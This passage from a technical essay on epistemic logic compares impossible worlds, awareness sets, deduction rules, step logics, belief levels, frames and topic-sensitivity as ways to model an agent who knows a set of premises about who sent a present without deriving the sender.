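Rantala's unstructured worlds avoid this problem, since a list can omit the long statement too. Halpern and Pucella examine the drawbacks of this freedom by comparing impossible worlds with awareness, the syntactic approach and algorithmic knowledge. The syntactic approach lists the formulas the agent knows at each world. Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for a given formula, and the agent knows the formulas that get a "Yes".

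Their first theorem, which they credit to Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues, is that for any finite set F of formulas and any consistent description of the facts, each of the four devices has a structure in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the formulas in F. The syntactic structure lists F, and the algorithm answers "Yes" to exactly the members of F. In the impossible-worlds structure, the agent considers a single impossible world whose list is F. In the awareness structure, F is the awareness set and the agent considers no world at all, so every formula is trivially true at every world considered and the agent knows exactly the formulas it is aware of. The result also holds for infinite sets, although in the algorithmic case a computer must be able to recognise the members of F.

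The second theorem follows from the first. If an agent can know any finite set of formulas and nothing else, no general principle about knowledge can hold in all these structures. "Whoever knows p∧q knows p" fails, and so does "whoever knows p knows that they know it". The only valid formulas are those that propositional logic makes valid when it treats each "the agent knows that φ" as a basic statement. Deciding validity is therefore exactly as hard as in propositional logic.

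Wansing regards this as a virtue. First-order logic has no laws about the word "parent", and anyone who wants to reason about parents adds axioms. He thinks "knows" should work the same way, because a real person's knowledge may follow no pattern. A designer who wants an agent's knowledge to follow a pattern can place conditions on the impossible worlds. For instance, requiring every impossible world that contains φ and φ→ψ to contain ψ makes knowledge closed under known implication. Wansing adds that a designer can limit such a rule to a chosen set of formulas. This nearly meets the recipient's specification, because the designer could impose every rule of logic on formulas built from b, h and s and none on formulas about Ann.

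Jago replies that if worlds can be arbitrary lists of statements, the model loses the idea that made impossible worlds attractive, which is that agents learn by ruling worlds out. Suppose an agent considers many worlds, some of them arbitrary lists. A single impossible world that lists exactly the statements true at all of them would give the agent the same knowledge. The model therefore needs only that one world, and it could just as well use the list without the world. Jago still sees a use for several worlds in modelling what an agent thinks might be true, since different worlds can represent different open options.

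### An impossible world for the recipient

The first theorem guarantees that some model fits the recipient, but the model's details affect what else the recipient knows, so it helps to build one by hand. Let w be the actual world, the only possible world that fits the whole base. The recipient considers w and one impossible world, u. Because the recipient considers w, everything the recipient knows is true. Since a is true at w, only u can keep a out of E.

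The simplest u contains six formulas: the four statements of the base, ¬b and s. The recipient then knows those six and nothing else, not even ¬b∧s. If u also contains every formula in b, h and s that is true at w, it satisfies all three demands in the same way as the hand-picked awareness set.

A situation of Levesque's kind can achieve the same result with less writing. Let u support both the truth and the falsity of b, the falsity of h and the truth of s, and leave a open. It supports a∨b because it supports b, and it supports b→h because it also supports ¬b. It also supports the other two base statements and every formula in b, h and s that is true at w. The modeller now does the selecting by choosing u, and the logic does not constrain that choice. The recipient also knows (a∨b)∧¬b, because u supports it, and this is unwelcome because the secret follows from it in one step.

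A stranger kind of world avoids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes a 1980 construction by the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom that superposes two possible worlds. A statement is true at the superposed world if it is true at either component. Whatever follows from a single true statement is true there too, but two true statements may have a false conjunction. In the example of the present, one component can be a world where Ben sent it from Hull, Ann did not send it and the last vase is gone. The other can be a world where neither of them sent it, nobody posted it in Hull and the last vase is gone. The first supplies a∨b, and the second supplies b→h, ¬h, a→s, ¬b and s. Ann sent the present in neither component, so a is false at the superposed world.

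The three versions of u give the recipient different knowledge:

| Statement | Six-formula list | Levesque situation | Superposed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base, ¬b and s | known | known | known |
| ¬b∧s | not known | known | known |
| (a∨b)∧¬b | not known | known | not known |
| a∨(b∧¬b) | not known | known | not known |
| a, ¬¬a and a∧s | not known | not known | not known |

With the superposed world, the recipient knows the whole base and every consequence of it in the vocabulary b, h and s. It doesn't know a, and because its knowledge is closed under inference from one premise, it doesn't know any rewording of a or any other single statement that entails a. This is the most complete description of the recipient so far. However, the recipient knows a∨b and knows ¬b but doesn't know their conjunction, although it does know the conjunction of ¬b and s. The modeller produced that pattern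 by choosing which possible worlds to superpose.

### When one world must be possible

The proof of the first theorem relied on agents that considered either no world at all or only an impossible one. Halpern and Pucella show that some principles hold again in the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches once the agent has to consider at least one possible world. Everything the agent knows must then be true at that world, so it cannot know both p and ¬p. It also cannot know both ¬p and "I know that p", because p is true at any possible world that the agent considers and where it knows p.

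Models with impossible worlds also require that an agent that knows that it knows ψ knows ψ, and that an agent that knows "I know p or I know q" knows p or knows q. An agent with an awareness set need not meet these conditions, because the set may contain "I know ψ" without containing ψ. If the model also requires the actual world to be among those the agent considers possible, everything the agent knows must be true, and all the other restrictions follow from this principle in both frameworks.

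These principles require an agent's knowledge to be consistent and true, and what it knows about its own knowledge to be somewhat coherent. None of them requires an agent who knows a∨b and ¬b to know a. The recipient built above considers the actual world possible and satisfies all of them.

The two frameworks differ more when a model includes probabilities. The usual method distributes probability over the worlds an agent considers, and a statement's probability is the total for the worlds where it is true. In awareness models all those worlds are logically sound, so all the laws of probability hold and logically equivalent statements have the same probability. For the recipient, w is the only logically sound world left open, so an awareness model that leaves a out of explicit knowledge still gives it probability 1. A recipient who bet according to these probabilities would bet everything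 on Ann.

Under impossible worlds the probabilities can be lower. If the recipient gives w and the superposed u probability ½ each, a and ¬a each have probability ½, which seems right for someone with no idea whether Ann sent the present. However, ¬b is true at both worlds and has probability 1, while b is true only at u and has probability ½, so the two add up to 1½. Halpern and Pucella show that such sums can also fall below 1. In the weakest version of these models, where the agent need not consider any possible world, a probability must still lie between 0 and 1 and a known statement must have a probability above 0, but equivalent statements can have different probabilities. Halpern and Pucella think this freedom suits an agent with limited resources, because awareness sets restrict what such an agent knows but leave its probabilities perfect.

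### Where the faulty world comes from

The recipient can easily be described in several ways, but these descriptions don't explain why u stays among the worlds the recipient considers. Halpern and Pucella raise this question for all four approaches, since a modeller has to say where the list, awareness set, algorithm or impossible world comes from. They connect impossible worlds with agents who make mistakes in imagining how things could be.

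Their example is Alice, who doesn't know which of several numbers are prime. She starts with a rough description of the options, in which any combination of the numbers might be prime. With k numbers that makes 2ᵏ worlds, of which only one is possible. A quick test then removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. It might show that 3 is prime but not whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. As Alice thinks longer, she can apply stronger tests and remove more worlds. This explains her ignorance, which comes from a rough description and a weak test and diminishes as the test improves.

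The recipient's ignorance doesn't fit it. At u, a∨b and ¬b are true but a is not, so a test for single steps of reasoning would exclude u. A test weak enough to admit u would also admit worlds that contain b→h and ¬h without ¬b, because the missing step has the same form, and the recipient would then fail to know ¬b. Bjerring found more generally, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, that unrestricted impossible worlds make it easy to model agents who can't manage elementary deductions and much harder to model competent ones. Keeping u while removing all the worlds with similar faults would require an exemption for Ann, and whoever wrote the exemption would be choosing the list again.

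Yudkowsky's mathematician is in the same position. A world where 333 is prime is as easy to write down as any other, but a mathematician whose tests didn't rule it out would presumably also be unsure whether 111 and 303 are prime, since adding up the digits shows that all three are divisible by 3. If her tests improved with practice, that world would be among the first she ruled out.

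## Reasoning limited by rules, steps or effort

Awareness sets and impossible worlds can describe an agent that lacks a conclusion, but a modeller has to choose which one. Other systems describe the reasoning itself. They give the agent a base and a way of drawing inferences, and the agent believes what it has derived. It can then lack a consequence of the base because it has no rule that leads to it, has not reached it yet, or does not spend the effort needed. If one of these reasons applied to a but not to anything the recipient of the present wants, the modeller would not have to choose the missing conclusion by hand.

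### Incomplete rules

The classic system of this kind is Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, which he presented in 1983 and expanded into a book in 1986. As Jago explains in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, each agent in the model has a base set of beliefs and a set of deduction rules, and believes everything that can be derived from the base with those rules, however many applications that takes. The rules may be incomplete, so that some consequences of the base cannot be derived. An agent with complete rules is logically omniscient, so the model can avoid omniscience only by weakening the agent's logic.

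Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* adds rules of this kind to a possible-worlds model, so that the model represents both implicit and explicit knowledge. The agent starts from a finite set of observations. It implicitly knows whatever is true in every state where it would have made the same observations, and it explicitly knows whatever its rules derive from those observations.

Pucella's main example comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who in 1983 described an eavesdropper on coded messages. The eavesdropper can take a message apart and can decrypt it with the right key, but has no rule for breaking a cipher. Suppose it intercepts a message m in encrypted form and, separately, the key to m, which is also encrypted. In Pucella's model it implicitly knows that it possesses m, because m is inside something it has intercepted, but does not explicitly know this. If it then intercepts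 the key to the key, it can decrypt the key to m and then m itself.

The eavesdropper can read many messages but not m, because it lacks the key to m. The rules themselves treat all messages alike. The eavesdropper is therefore like the neighbour, who never learned that Ann or Ben sent the present. The recipient isn't missing any such information, so this is not the selective gap the recipient wants.

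Removing a rule from the recipient's logic can block simple conclusions and still leave a derivable. Pucella lists eleven rules that capture part of ordinary logic, take very little time to apply and do not allow reasoning by cases. Given "Ann or Ben sent it", "if Ann sent it, it came by train" and "if Ben sent it, it came by train", they do not yield "it came by train". But they do yield a. Written with only "and" and "not", statement 1 of the base is ¬(¬a∧¬b) and statement 2 is ¬(b∧¬h). One rule derives ¬φ from ¬(φ∧¬ψ) and ¬ψ. It gives ¬b from statements 2 and 3, and then ¬¬a from statement 1 and ¬b. Another rule removes the double negation.

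Deleting the rule used for most of these steps stops the recipient from deriving a, but it also stops it from deriving ¬b and from taking the same step on any other subject. The recipient could know that the cat sits on the sofa whenever it is in, see an empty sofa, and be unable to conclude that the cat is out. Deleting the double-negation rule instead still lets the recipient derive ¬¬a, which reveals the secret. It also stops the recipient from deriving s, because statement 4 needs a itself.

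A modeller could delete a single instance of a rule instead of the whole rule. Pucella defines a deductive system as a set of pairs, each made up of some premises and a conclusion, and notes that a general rule is a convenient way of writing down all its instances. The modeller could therefore remove only the instance that leads from statement 1 and ¬b to ¬¬a. This works with the eleven rules, but the recipient can no longer derive s either, because every derivation of s with these rules uses a.

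To recover s, the recipient has to start by combining statements 1 and 4 into b∨s. This step uses the resolution rule, which derives ψ∨χ from φ∨ψ and ¬φ∨χ. But the same rule also combines statements 1 and 2 into "Ann sent it or somebody posted it in Hull". Since nobody posted it in Hull, a follows by a route that deleting the instance doesn't block. The modeller therefore has to forbid every inference that ends in a, whatever its premises. This is again a filter, but it now applies to each conclusion as it is derived.

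### One inference at a time

Jago borrows the phrase "final tray" to describe the deduction model, which records what an agent would have derived given unlimited time and memory. Other logics record the intermediate stages of reasoning, so an agent can have complete rules and still lack a conclusion for now. In the step logic of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, beliefs carry a time stamp, and premises held at step t yield their conclusion at step t+1. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues built on this idea in their timed reasoning logic. In both systems, the agent's current beliefs and rules determine its next state. Jago lets the agent choose which inference to draw next, so his logic can distinguish what an agent can derive in a given number of steps from what it must derive.

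A state in Jago's models is a set of sentences, each either a literal or a rule of the form "if these literals, then that one". A rule matches a state if the state contains the rule and its conditions but not its conclusion. Each matching rule gives one possible next state, which adds only that rule's conclusion to the present state. A state that no rule matches leads only to a copy of itself.

Jago's example is a shop program with two rules. Customers who have spent more than 1,000 are premium customers, and premium customers get 10% off any product. Jones has spent more than 1,000, and the shop sells an iBook and sunglasses. The program first derives that Jones is a premium customer. It can then derive the discount on either product, and then on the other. So it can believe that Jones gets the iBook discount after two steps, and it must believe this after three.

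Jago's simplified language has no "or", so the example of the present needs a little rewriting. The recipient starts with ¬h and the rules "if ¬h, then ¬b", "if ¬b, then a" and "if a, then s". A further rule, "if ¬b, then s", lets it reach s without going through a. The only possible first step is to ¬b. The second step can be to a or to s. A recipient that picks s then holds ¬h, ¬b and s but not a, even though it has all its rules and nobody has weakened its logic or filtered its beliefs.

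The description holds for exactly one step. The only rule that now matches is "if ¬b, then a", so every next state contains a. Jago proves two results that generalise this. Two copies of an agent that start with the same beliefs and make different choices can still reach states where their beliefs are the same again. An agent with finitely many rules stops only when no rule can add a new conclusion, which takes at most as many steps as its rules have different conclusions. The recipient's rules have three different conclusions, so it believes a after three steps whatever it chose.

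Jago suggests using the logic to check whether a program allows an agent to reach a state that its developer wants to rule out. A developer who required that the recipient never hold a, for example, would have to reject this program. For a fixed program, this check is NP-complete, which means that a computer can verify a proposed answer quickly but may need a long time to find one.

The recipient's region contains infinitely many statements, however, and a reasoner with rules for building conjunctions and disjunctions never runs out of things to derive. It could postpone the conclusion a forever and still eventually derive every other conclusion, but its schedule would have to skip an inference that is available at every step. A reasoner is fair if it eventually draws every inference that stays available. A fair reasoner derives a, so postponing a amounts to withholding it only when the schedule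 treats a differently from every other conclusion and is therefore a filter.

Ho Ngoc Duc's logic has an operator for eventual belief, which means "after some sequence of inferences the agent believes φ". By the logic's theorems, an agent can eventually believe every logical truth of propositional logic. Jago objects that some of these truths are too long for any agent to store. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the recipient, because a is a single symbol.

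A limit on memory doesn't help either. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) mentions work by Alechina and colleagues that bounds the set of formulas an agent may believe at one time. A recipient with a full memory might have no room for a, but it would also have no room for most of its region.

Jago also suggests an extension with rules that delete a literal from memory. The recipient could have a rule that deletes a as soon as it appears. But the rule "if ¬b, then a" would match again, so the recipient would keep finding out who sent the present and forgetting it. To stop the cycle, the recipient would also have to give up a premise or a rule, as agents do in theories of belief contraction.

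### Levels of effort

A third way to leave conclusions underived is to fix how much effort an agent puts into reasoning and ask what it then believes. In *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds*, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2020) number the levels of effort from 0 upwards and write Bₖφ for "the agent believes φ at level k". Their *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* extends the logic to agents with beliefs about their own beliefs.

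The worlds in these logics, called extended worlds, are like the situations in Levesque's logic of explicit belief, except that each atom must be true, false or both. Every extended world therefore supports every propositional logical truth. The agent's state is a set e of extended worlds. If the agent believes its base and nothing more, e contains every extended world that supports the base. At level 0 the agent believes whatever all the worlds in e support.

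At level 0, the recipient therefore believes the four statements but not ¬b, a or s. As in Levesque's logic, the recipient also believes that either Ann sent it or some basic statement is both true and false. To believe a, the recipient has to rule out worlds that contain contradictions, and it rules out some of them at each level.

A world rules out b if b is false there, rules out ¬b if b is true there, and rules out neither if b is both. The set e eliminates a world w if some atom has the value "both" at every world in e that rules out at least as much as w does. So the agent can rule out everything w does only by treating that atom as contradictory. One round of the procedure removes all the worlds that e eliminates. The agent believes φ at level k if φ has support at every world left after k rounds.

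Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that the logic has these properties:

- **Expressiveness.** The agent believes every statement in its base at level 0.
- **Cumulativity.** Whatever the agent believes at level k, it also believes at level k+1.
- **Soundness.** If the agent believes φ at any level because of its base, then φ follows from the base.
- **Eventual completeness.** If φ follows from the base, then there is a level at which the agent believes φ.
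- **Tractability.** For a fixed level and short statements, the time needed to work out whether the agent believes φ grows only polynomially with the number of statements in the base.

Soundness holds because a world where every atom is exactly one of true or false is never eliminated. Tractability is limited because each round can combine any two statements, and the number of statements to track can rise steeply from level to level.

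Another of their theorems connects the rounds to resolution. Write the base as a set C of clauses, where a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". One step of resolution takes a clause containing some atom p and a clause containing ¬p, and produces a new clause from their remaining literals. Let RP(C) be C together with every clause that one such step produces from it, and let RPᵏ(C) be the result of applying RP k times. Then the worlds left after k rounds of elimination are exactly the worlds that support every clause in RPᵏ(C).

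This gives a simple test for belief. The agent believes φ at level k exactly when, after φ is converted to clauses, each clause either contains a literal and its negation or includes all the literals of some clause in RPᵏ(C). For example, an agent that has derived the clause {s} also believes s∨h, because {s,h} includes {s}.

### The present, level by level

The recipient's base consists of the clauses {a,b}, {¬b,h}, {¬h} and {¬a,s}. Two rounds of resolution produce everything there is to produce.

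| Level | New clauses | What the recipient newly believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a,b}, {¬b,h}, {¬h}, {¬a,s} | The four statements of the base |
| 1 | {¬b}, {a,h}, {b,s} | Ben did not send it. Ann sent it or somebody posted it in Hull. Ben sent it or the shop has sold its last vase. |
| 2 | {a}, {s}, {h,s} | Ann sent it. The shop has sold its last vase. |

The recipient wants s but not a. It has neither at level 1 and gets both at level 2, and no level gives it one without the other.

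The conclusions a and s become derivable at the same level because the same faulty worlds block both. At level 0, only three worlds that support the base make both a and s false.

| World | a | s | b | h | Eliminated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | false | false | both | false | round 1 |
| v₂ | false | false | true | both | round 1 |
| v₃ | false | false | both | both | round 2 |

World v₁ rules out a, s and h. Any world of e that rules out these three must give b the value "both", because statement 1 needs some support for b and statement 2 needs some support for ¬b, so the first round removes v₁. The same round removes v₂ because of h. World v₃ rules out only a and s. Worlds v₁ and v₂ also rule out a and s, and no atom has the value "both" in all three worlds, so v₃ survives the first round and keeps both a and s out of the recipient's beliefs at level 1. Once v₁ and v₂ are gone,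 every remaining world that rules out a and s gives b the value "both", so the second round removes v₃.

The tie between a and s is not just an accident of rounding. A resolution step combines two clauses, so k rounds can combine at most 2ᵏ statements of the base. Deriving ¬b takes two statements, a takes three, and s takes all four. Level 2 allows four, so it covers both a and s. Counting premises one by one would separate them, but it would make the unwanted conclusion easier to reach than the wanted one. A recipient limited to three premises would learn that Ann sent the present and never learn about the vase.

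The result also depends on how the base is written. Lakemeyer and Levesque point out that an agent whose base is p and p→q differs at level 0 from one whose base also contains q, although the two bases are logically equivalent. Suppose someone adds s, which already follows from the recipient's base, as a fifth statement. At level 1 the recipient now believes ¬b, ¬h and s, and so every consequence of its base in the vocabulary b, h and s, but it doesn't believe a. All three demands then hold at level 1, because whoever added s did part of the recipient's reasoning for it and chose which part to do.

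In principle, a level could separate the secret from the rest if the secret were hard enough to derive. A finite vocabulary has only finitely many clauses, so some level is high enough to derive everything in the region. If a needed a higher level, a recipient at this one would have the whole region and lack a. But the separation would be fragile. Suppose the recipient also knows that the first depot had the present, and knows ten statements about how parcels travel, "if the first depot had it, so did the second" and so on. Concluding that the last depot had it takes all eleven statements, and therefore level 4. A recipient that reasons far enough to follow its parcel therefore derives a two levels earlier. By eventual completeness and cumulativity, any recipient that keeps raising its level until it can answer every question in its region will also derive a, unless a needs a higher level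 than all of those questions.

Earlier logics of belief levels do worse in this example. Lakemeyer and Levesque explain that in the systems Yongmei Liu and colleagues began in 2004, every level is closed under unit propagation, which is resolution with a clause that contains a single literal. The recipient has such a clause, {¬h}, and can use it to derive ¬b, then a, then s, all at level 0. Higher levels in those systems allow reasoning by cases, which the recipient doesn't need. Lakemeyer and Levesque would like to add easy inferences of this kind at every level of their own logic. This would make the agent more lifelike, but it would also turn a into an immediate belief.

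With quantifiers, the level limits a second kind of effort. "There is someone such that, if that person drinks, everyone drinks" is a logical truth, but the agent doesn't believe it at level 0. Seeing that it is true requires considering two candidates for that person, and an agent at level k may consider k+1. Combining beliefs can also take effort. An agent may believe at level 1 that somebody has one property and that somebody has another, but not believe the conjunction of the two statements until a higher level. The recipient needs this kind of failure, since it must not combine statement 1 with ¬b. But the effort depends on how many candidates the agent has to consider at once, and it would be the same if the statements were about Hull.

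### A price on content

Rules, steps and levels all measure inferences by their form or number, but the recipient would need a measure that depends on what an inference is about. In 2016, Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini published a logic of resource-bounded agents which, according to Arthaud and Rinard, limits an agent's perceptive and inferential steps. If the limit only counts steps, it has the same problem with a and s as belief levels do.

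Arthaud and Rinard's logic goes a little way towards setting a separate requirement for each statement. Each agent has a depth, and it can know a statement only if the statement's "knows that" operators are nested no deeper than that. They prove that if k children are muddy, an agent that solves the muddy children puzzle must have depth at least k−1. But within its depth, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. None of the statements about the present mentions anyone's knowledge, so an agent of depth 0 that knows the base also knows a.

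Resolution makes it easy to see the effect of restricting steps by their content. Suppose the recipient may take any step except one whose result contains the atom a. From the base, it may derive {¬b} and {b,s}, but not {a,h}. In the next round it may derive {s} and {h,s}, but not {a}. After that, no permitted step gives anything new. The recipient has kept the whole base and derived ¬b and s, so it holds every consequence in the vocabulary b, h and s, but it does not hold a. It doesn't hold ¬¬a or a∧s either, because turning them into clauses produces {a}. This meets all three demands without a written list of the recipient's beliefs.

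The same method works for any base. Resolving each clause that contains a with each clause that contains ¬a gives clauses without a, apart from trivial ones, so the recipient may derive all of them. Together with the clauses that never mentioned a, they entail every consequence of the base that doesn't mention a, and ordinary resolution can find those consequences. The recipient can therefore reason without limit about everything except Ann, even after it learns new facts. A hand-picked awareness set would need revising each time the recipient learned something new, and atom-generated awareness avoids this only by giving up statements 1 and 4.

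The ban has to be absolute. If deriving a only took a thousand times as much effort as deriving any other conclusion, a recipient that kept reasoning would eventually derive it, and a would again only be delayed. The ban also leaves a visible gap, because the recipient believes a∨b and ¬b but does not infer a, although it draws the matching conclusion from any other pair of statements of the same form. Apart from logical truths such as a∨¬a, the recipient has the same beliefs as in the earlier model that paired the actual world with a situation in which b is both true and false. The modeller had to add that faulty situation by hand, while here a ban on one word is enough.

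The reasoning process can apply the ban only if it can identify the word to look for, which is easy when a single atom carries the secret. Suppose the recipient learns that the sender used green ink if and only if the sender was Ann. Let g stand for green ink. Statement 1 and "if Ann sent it, the ink was green" give b∨g, and ¬b then gives g. No derived clause contains a, so the ban permits each step, and the recipient concludes that the ink was green. A penalty on content would have to cover g as well. Its designer could add g to the list only by foreseeing that someone would mention the ink. Otherwise the process itself has to detect that g is equivalent to a given everything the recipient believes, which requires drawing inferences about who sent the present.

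## Belief divided by frame of mind or subject matter

A rule against deriving a has to mention a. Another family of logics divides an agent's beliefs into groups. The agent reasons fully within each group but never combines beliefs from different groups. The recipient could then fail to derive a because statement 1 is in one group and ¬b is in another, and no rule would have to mention Ann.

### Several sets of worlds

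Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic of this kind, the logic of local reasoning, alongside their awareness logic. In the standard semantics, an agent's information at a world leaves open a single set of worlds. Here the agent has several sets, called frames, and each contains the worlds the agent considers possible in one frame of mind. Fagin and colleagues mention physicists who work with both quantum theory and general relativity, although they suspect that the two are incompatible. The clause for explicit knowledge becomes:

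Eφ is true at w exactly when the agent has at least one frame at w in which φ is true at every world.

An agent with one frame is the standard agent. An agent with two frames may know p in one frame and ¬p in the other. It still doesn't know p∧¬p, because no world makes that true and *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* requires every frame to contain at least one world.

Two forms of closure still hold. The agent knows every logical truth, since a logical truth holds at every world of any frame. It also knows whatever follows from a single statement it knows, because the frame that supports the statement also supports its consequences. Fagin and colleagues show that, if frames can be empty, adding these two principles to ordinary propositional logic gives a complete set of axioms. Requiring every frame to contain a world adds a third principle, that no agent knows a contradiction.

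Closure fails when a conclusion depends on two pieces of knowledge that no single frame supports together. An agent can then know φ and know ψ without knowing φ∧ψ, or know p and p→q without knowing q. This also makes it easier to check whether a description of such agents is consistent. The problem is NP-complete for any number of agents, but PSPACE-complete in the standard logic.

Implicit knowledge (I) combines the agent's frames. A statement is in I when it is true at every world that belongs to all of them. Fagin and colleagues also note that closure under known implication holds again if the agent always has some frame that combines what it knows in the others.

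### The present in two frames

Suppose the recipient holds statements 1 and 4 in one frame, and statements 2 and 3 in another. Of the sixteen possible worlds, eight make statements 1 and 4 true, and Ann did not send the present in four of those. Four worlds make statements 2 and 3 true. Ben sent it in none of these, and Ann sent it in only two. The recipient therefore knows the whole base and ¬b, but doesn't know a. The actual world belongs to both frames, so everything the recipient knows is true. It is also the only world the frames share, so a is in I. Since a is in I but the recipient doesn't know it, a is underived, as the specification requires.

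However, the recipient doesn't know the base as a single statement, the conjunction of statements 1, 2 and 3. In this logic, anyone who knows a statement also knows everything that follows from it alone. The conjunction entails a, so a recipient who knew it would know who sent the present.

The recipient also no longer believes s, because each frame includes worlds where the vase is still in the shop. Moving statement 4 to the other frame doesn't help, because deriving s takes all four statements and deriving a takes only the first three. Any frame with enough premises to derive s therefore also has enough to derive a.

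The most generous division lets the frames overlap and gives each one as many statements as it can hold without supporting a.

| Statements in the frame | Conclusions it adds |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | a∨h, b∨s, h∨s |
| 1, 3 and 4 | b∨s |
| 2, 3 and 4 | ¬b |

The recipient now knows b∨s and ¬b, but still not s.

Frames also prevent the recipient from drawing conclusions that would reveal nothing about who sent the present. Suppose the recipient learns that anything from Ann or Ben comes by post, and that a posted present not sent from Hull must have passed through Leeds. It follows that the present passed through Leeds, whoever sent it. The recipient can't draw this conclusion under the two-frame division, because it requires statements 1 and 3, which are in different frames. The overlapping division can allow the conclusion, since one of its frames contains both statements. But every division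 that withholds *a* also loses every other conclusion whose premises are not all in one frame, even if the conclusion has nothing to do with Ann.

A modeller can put s back by hand, using the superposed world described earlier. That world and the actual world together are equivalent to two frames that contain only worlds where the last vase is gone. The recipient knows s in both frames, but no frame contains the four statements that support it.

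Letting one frame pass a result to the other would recover s with less help. The frame with statements 1 and 4 supports b∨s, which doesn't mention Ann. If the frame with statements 2 and 3 received b∨s, it would support s and still leave a open. The recipient would then meet all three demands, and the second frame would contain exactly what the neighbour knows. But results could pass in only one direction, because if the first frame received ¬b, which doesn't mention Ann either, it would support a. The logic of local reasoning has no operation for passing results between frames, so a modeller would have to add the one-way rule with the secret in mind.

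Some agents of this kind don't recognise that they have other frames. Fagin and colleagues call an agent narrow-minded if, at every world in each of its frames, that frame is the only one it has. Such an agent believes that its beliefs are consistent and that it draws every conclusion from known implications, even when neither is true. A narrow-minded agent with two frames must be wrong about something, because if the actual world belonged to either frame, the agent would have only that one. So an agent with two frames whose knowledge is all true can't be narrow-minded.

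### Knowledge limited by topic

Frames do not explain why some statements belong together. A natural answer is that they concern the same subject. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, divide the content of a sentence into its truth conditions (the set of worlds where it is true) and its topic (what it is about). "2+2=4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true at every world, but only the first is about addition.

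Topics have parts, and logical words add nothing to a topic. ¬φ has the same topic as φ, while φ∧ψ and φ∨ψ both have the topic of φ merged with the topic of ψ. The content of φ includes the content of ψ when ψ is true wherever φ is and the topic of ψ is part of the topic of φ. Hawke and colleagues hold that whoever knows a content knows its parts. Someone who knows that Jones is horrendously late already knows, without inference, that Jones is late. If an inference were needed, someone could fail to make it, and so know that Jones was horrendously late without knowing that Jones was late.

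Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, distinguish several logics built on this idea. The simplest uses one body of information and one stock of topics:

Eφ is true exactly when φ is true at every world the agent's information leaves open and the topic of φ is part of the topics the agent has grasped.

An agent's knowledge thus extends to a conclusion only if the agent has already grasped the conclusion's subject matter. Within the topics the agent has grasped, knowledge is fully closed, including under conjunction and known implication. If each atom has its own topic, this is equivalent to atom-generated awareness.

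The step from φ to φ∨ψ can fail because ψ may bring in a new topic. Steps that rely on necessary truths can also fail. Hawke and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that 113 guests attended a ball but not that the number of guests was prime.

### Why the topic condition lets the secret through

The topic of a∨b includes the topic of a, so a recipient who knows statement 1 has grasped everything a is about. As with atom-generated awareness, the recipient must therefore know a, unless we assume that they don't grasp the topic of Ann, in which case they can't know statements 1 and 4 either.

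Content inclusion makes the difficulty worse, because the content of a is part of the combined content of the first three statements. On this view, someone who held the three together would already know a, with no further inference to leave out. A logic could then keep an agent from knowing a only by keeping it from combining the three statements.

The topic condition withholds little when a conclusion follows by propositional logic alone. If a base entails a statement that mentions new atoms, then by interpolation it also entails a statement in its own vocabulary that by itself entails the first. Suppose the recipient has never thought of Dora as a possible sender. The base entails "Ann or Dora sent it", which the topic condition withholds because it mentions Dora. But the base entails this statement because it entails a, "Ann sent it", which the recipient knows. The condition therefore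 withholds the vaguer statement but not the secret itself. Besides weakened conclusions like this one, it withholds logical truths about unfamiliar subjects, such as "Dora sent it or she did not".

The topic account seems to do better with necessary connections that aren't matters of logical form, as in the case of the 113 guests. Rossi and Rosenkranz argue that much of this advantage disappears as soon as the agent grasps the missing topic. Their example is a trefoil knot. Every trefoil knot is chiral, which means that it can't be moved or rotated into its mirror image. Someone who sees that a shape is a trefoil knot may never have thought about chirality, and the condition correctly leaves "it is chiral" out of that person's knowledge. Suppose the person's information also covers the topic of chirality, and the person knows "it is a trefoil knot or it is chiral". This statement is true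 at exactly the worlds where the shape is chiral, and its topic includes chirality. On the topic account, the person is then in a position to know that the shape is chiral. But finding that out would seem to take expert testimony, advanced mathematics or difficult mental rotation, and grasping a topic provides none of these.

Yudkowsky's mathematician raises the same problem. She knows that 333 is either prime or not, so she has grasped the topic. "333 is not prime" has the same topic and is true at every possible world, so a logic with only possible worlds implies that she knows it.

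### Topics inside frames

Hawke and colleagues use topics and also divide an agent's knowledge into fragments, counting a statement as known if the agent knows it in at least one fragment. In the version that Rossi and Rosenkranz describe, each fragment has its own information and topics. Hawke and colleagues also hold that learning one thing can destroy knowledge of another. For example, Beth knows a theorem from her tutor and believes a false claim from her usually reliable professor. When she works out that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably doubts the tutor and no longer knows the theorem. Such a loss can't explain the recipient's gap, because nothing the recipient believes conflicts with the base.

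Two fragments with topics can describe the recipient. The first contains statements 1 and 4 and has every topic available. In it, the recipient knows a∨b and a→s but lacks the information needed for a. The second contains the information in all four statements but only the topics of b, h and s. In it, the recipient has the information needed for a but not the topic, and knows ¬b, ¬h, s and everything else the recipient wants in that vocabulary. Across the two fragments, the recipient therefore holds the base, lacks a and has the whole region.

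Neither topics nor frames achieve this alone. With topics but no frames, a is still derived, and with frames but no topics, the recipient loses s unless someone supplies it. However, the second fragment has the defect shown by the geometry student example in awareness logic, because it knows s because of statement 4, which is about something it can't consider.

### Answers to questions

Belief can also be divided by question, which is more flexible than dividing it by topic. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, makes belief depend on the question at issue. Mandelkern (2026) states the clause formally in the lecture notes *Mind & Language*. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer, and the agent leaves some cells open. The agent believes φ relative to that question when φ is true at every world in the open cells. The agent may also have no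 view on some questions.

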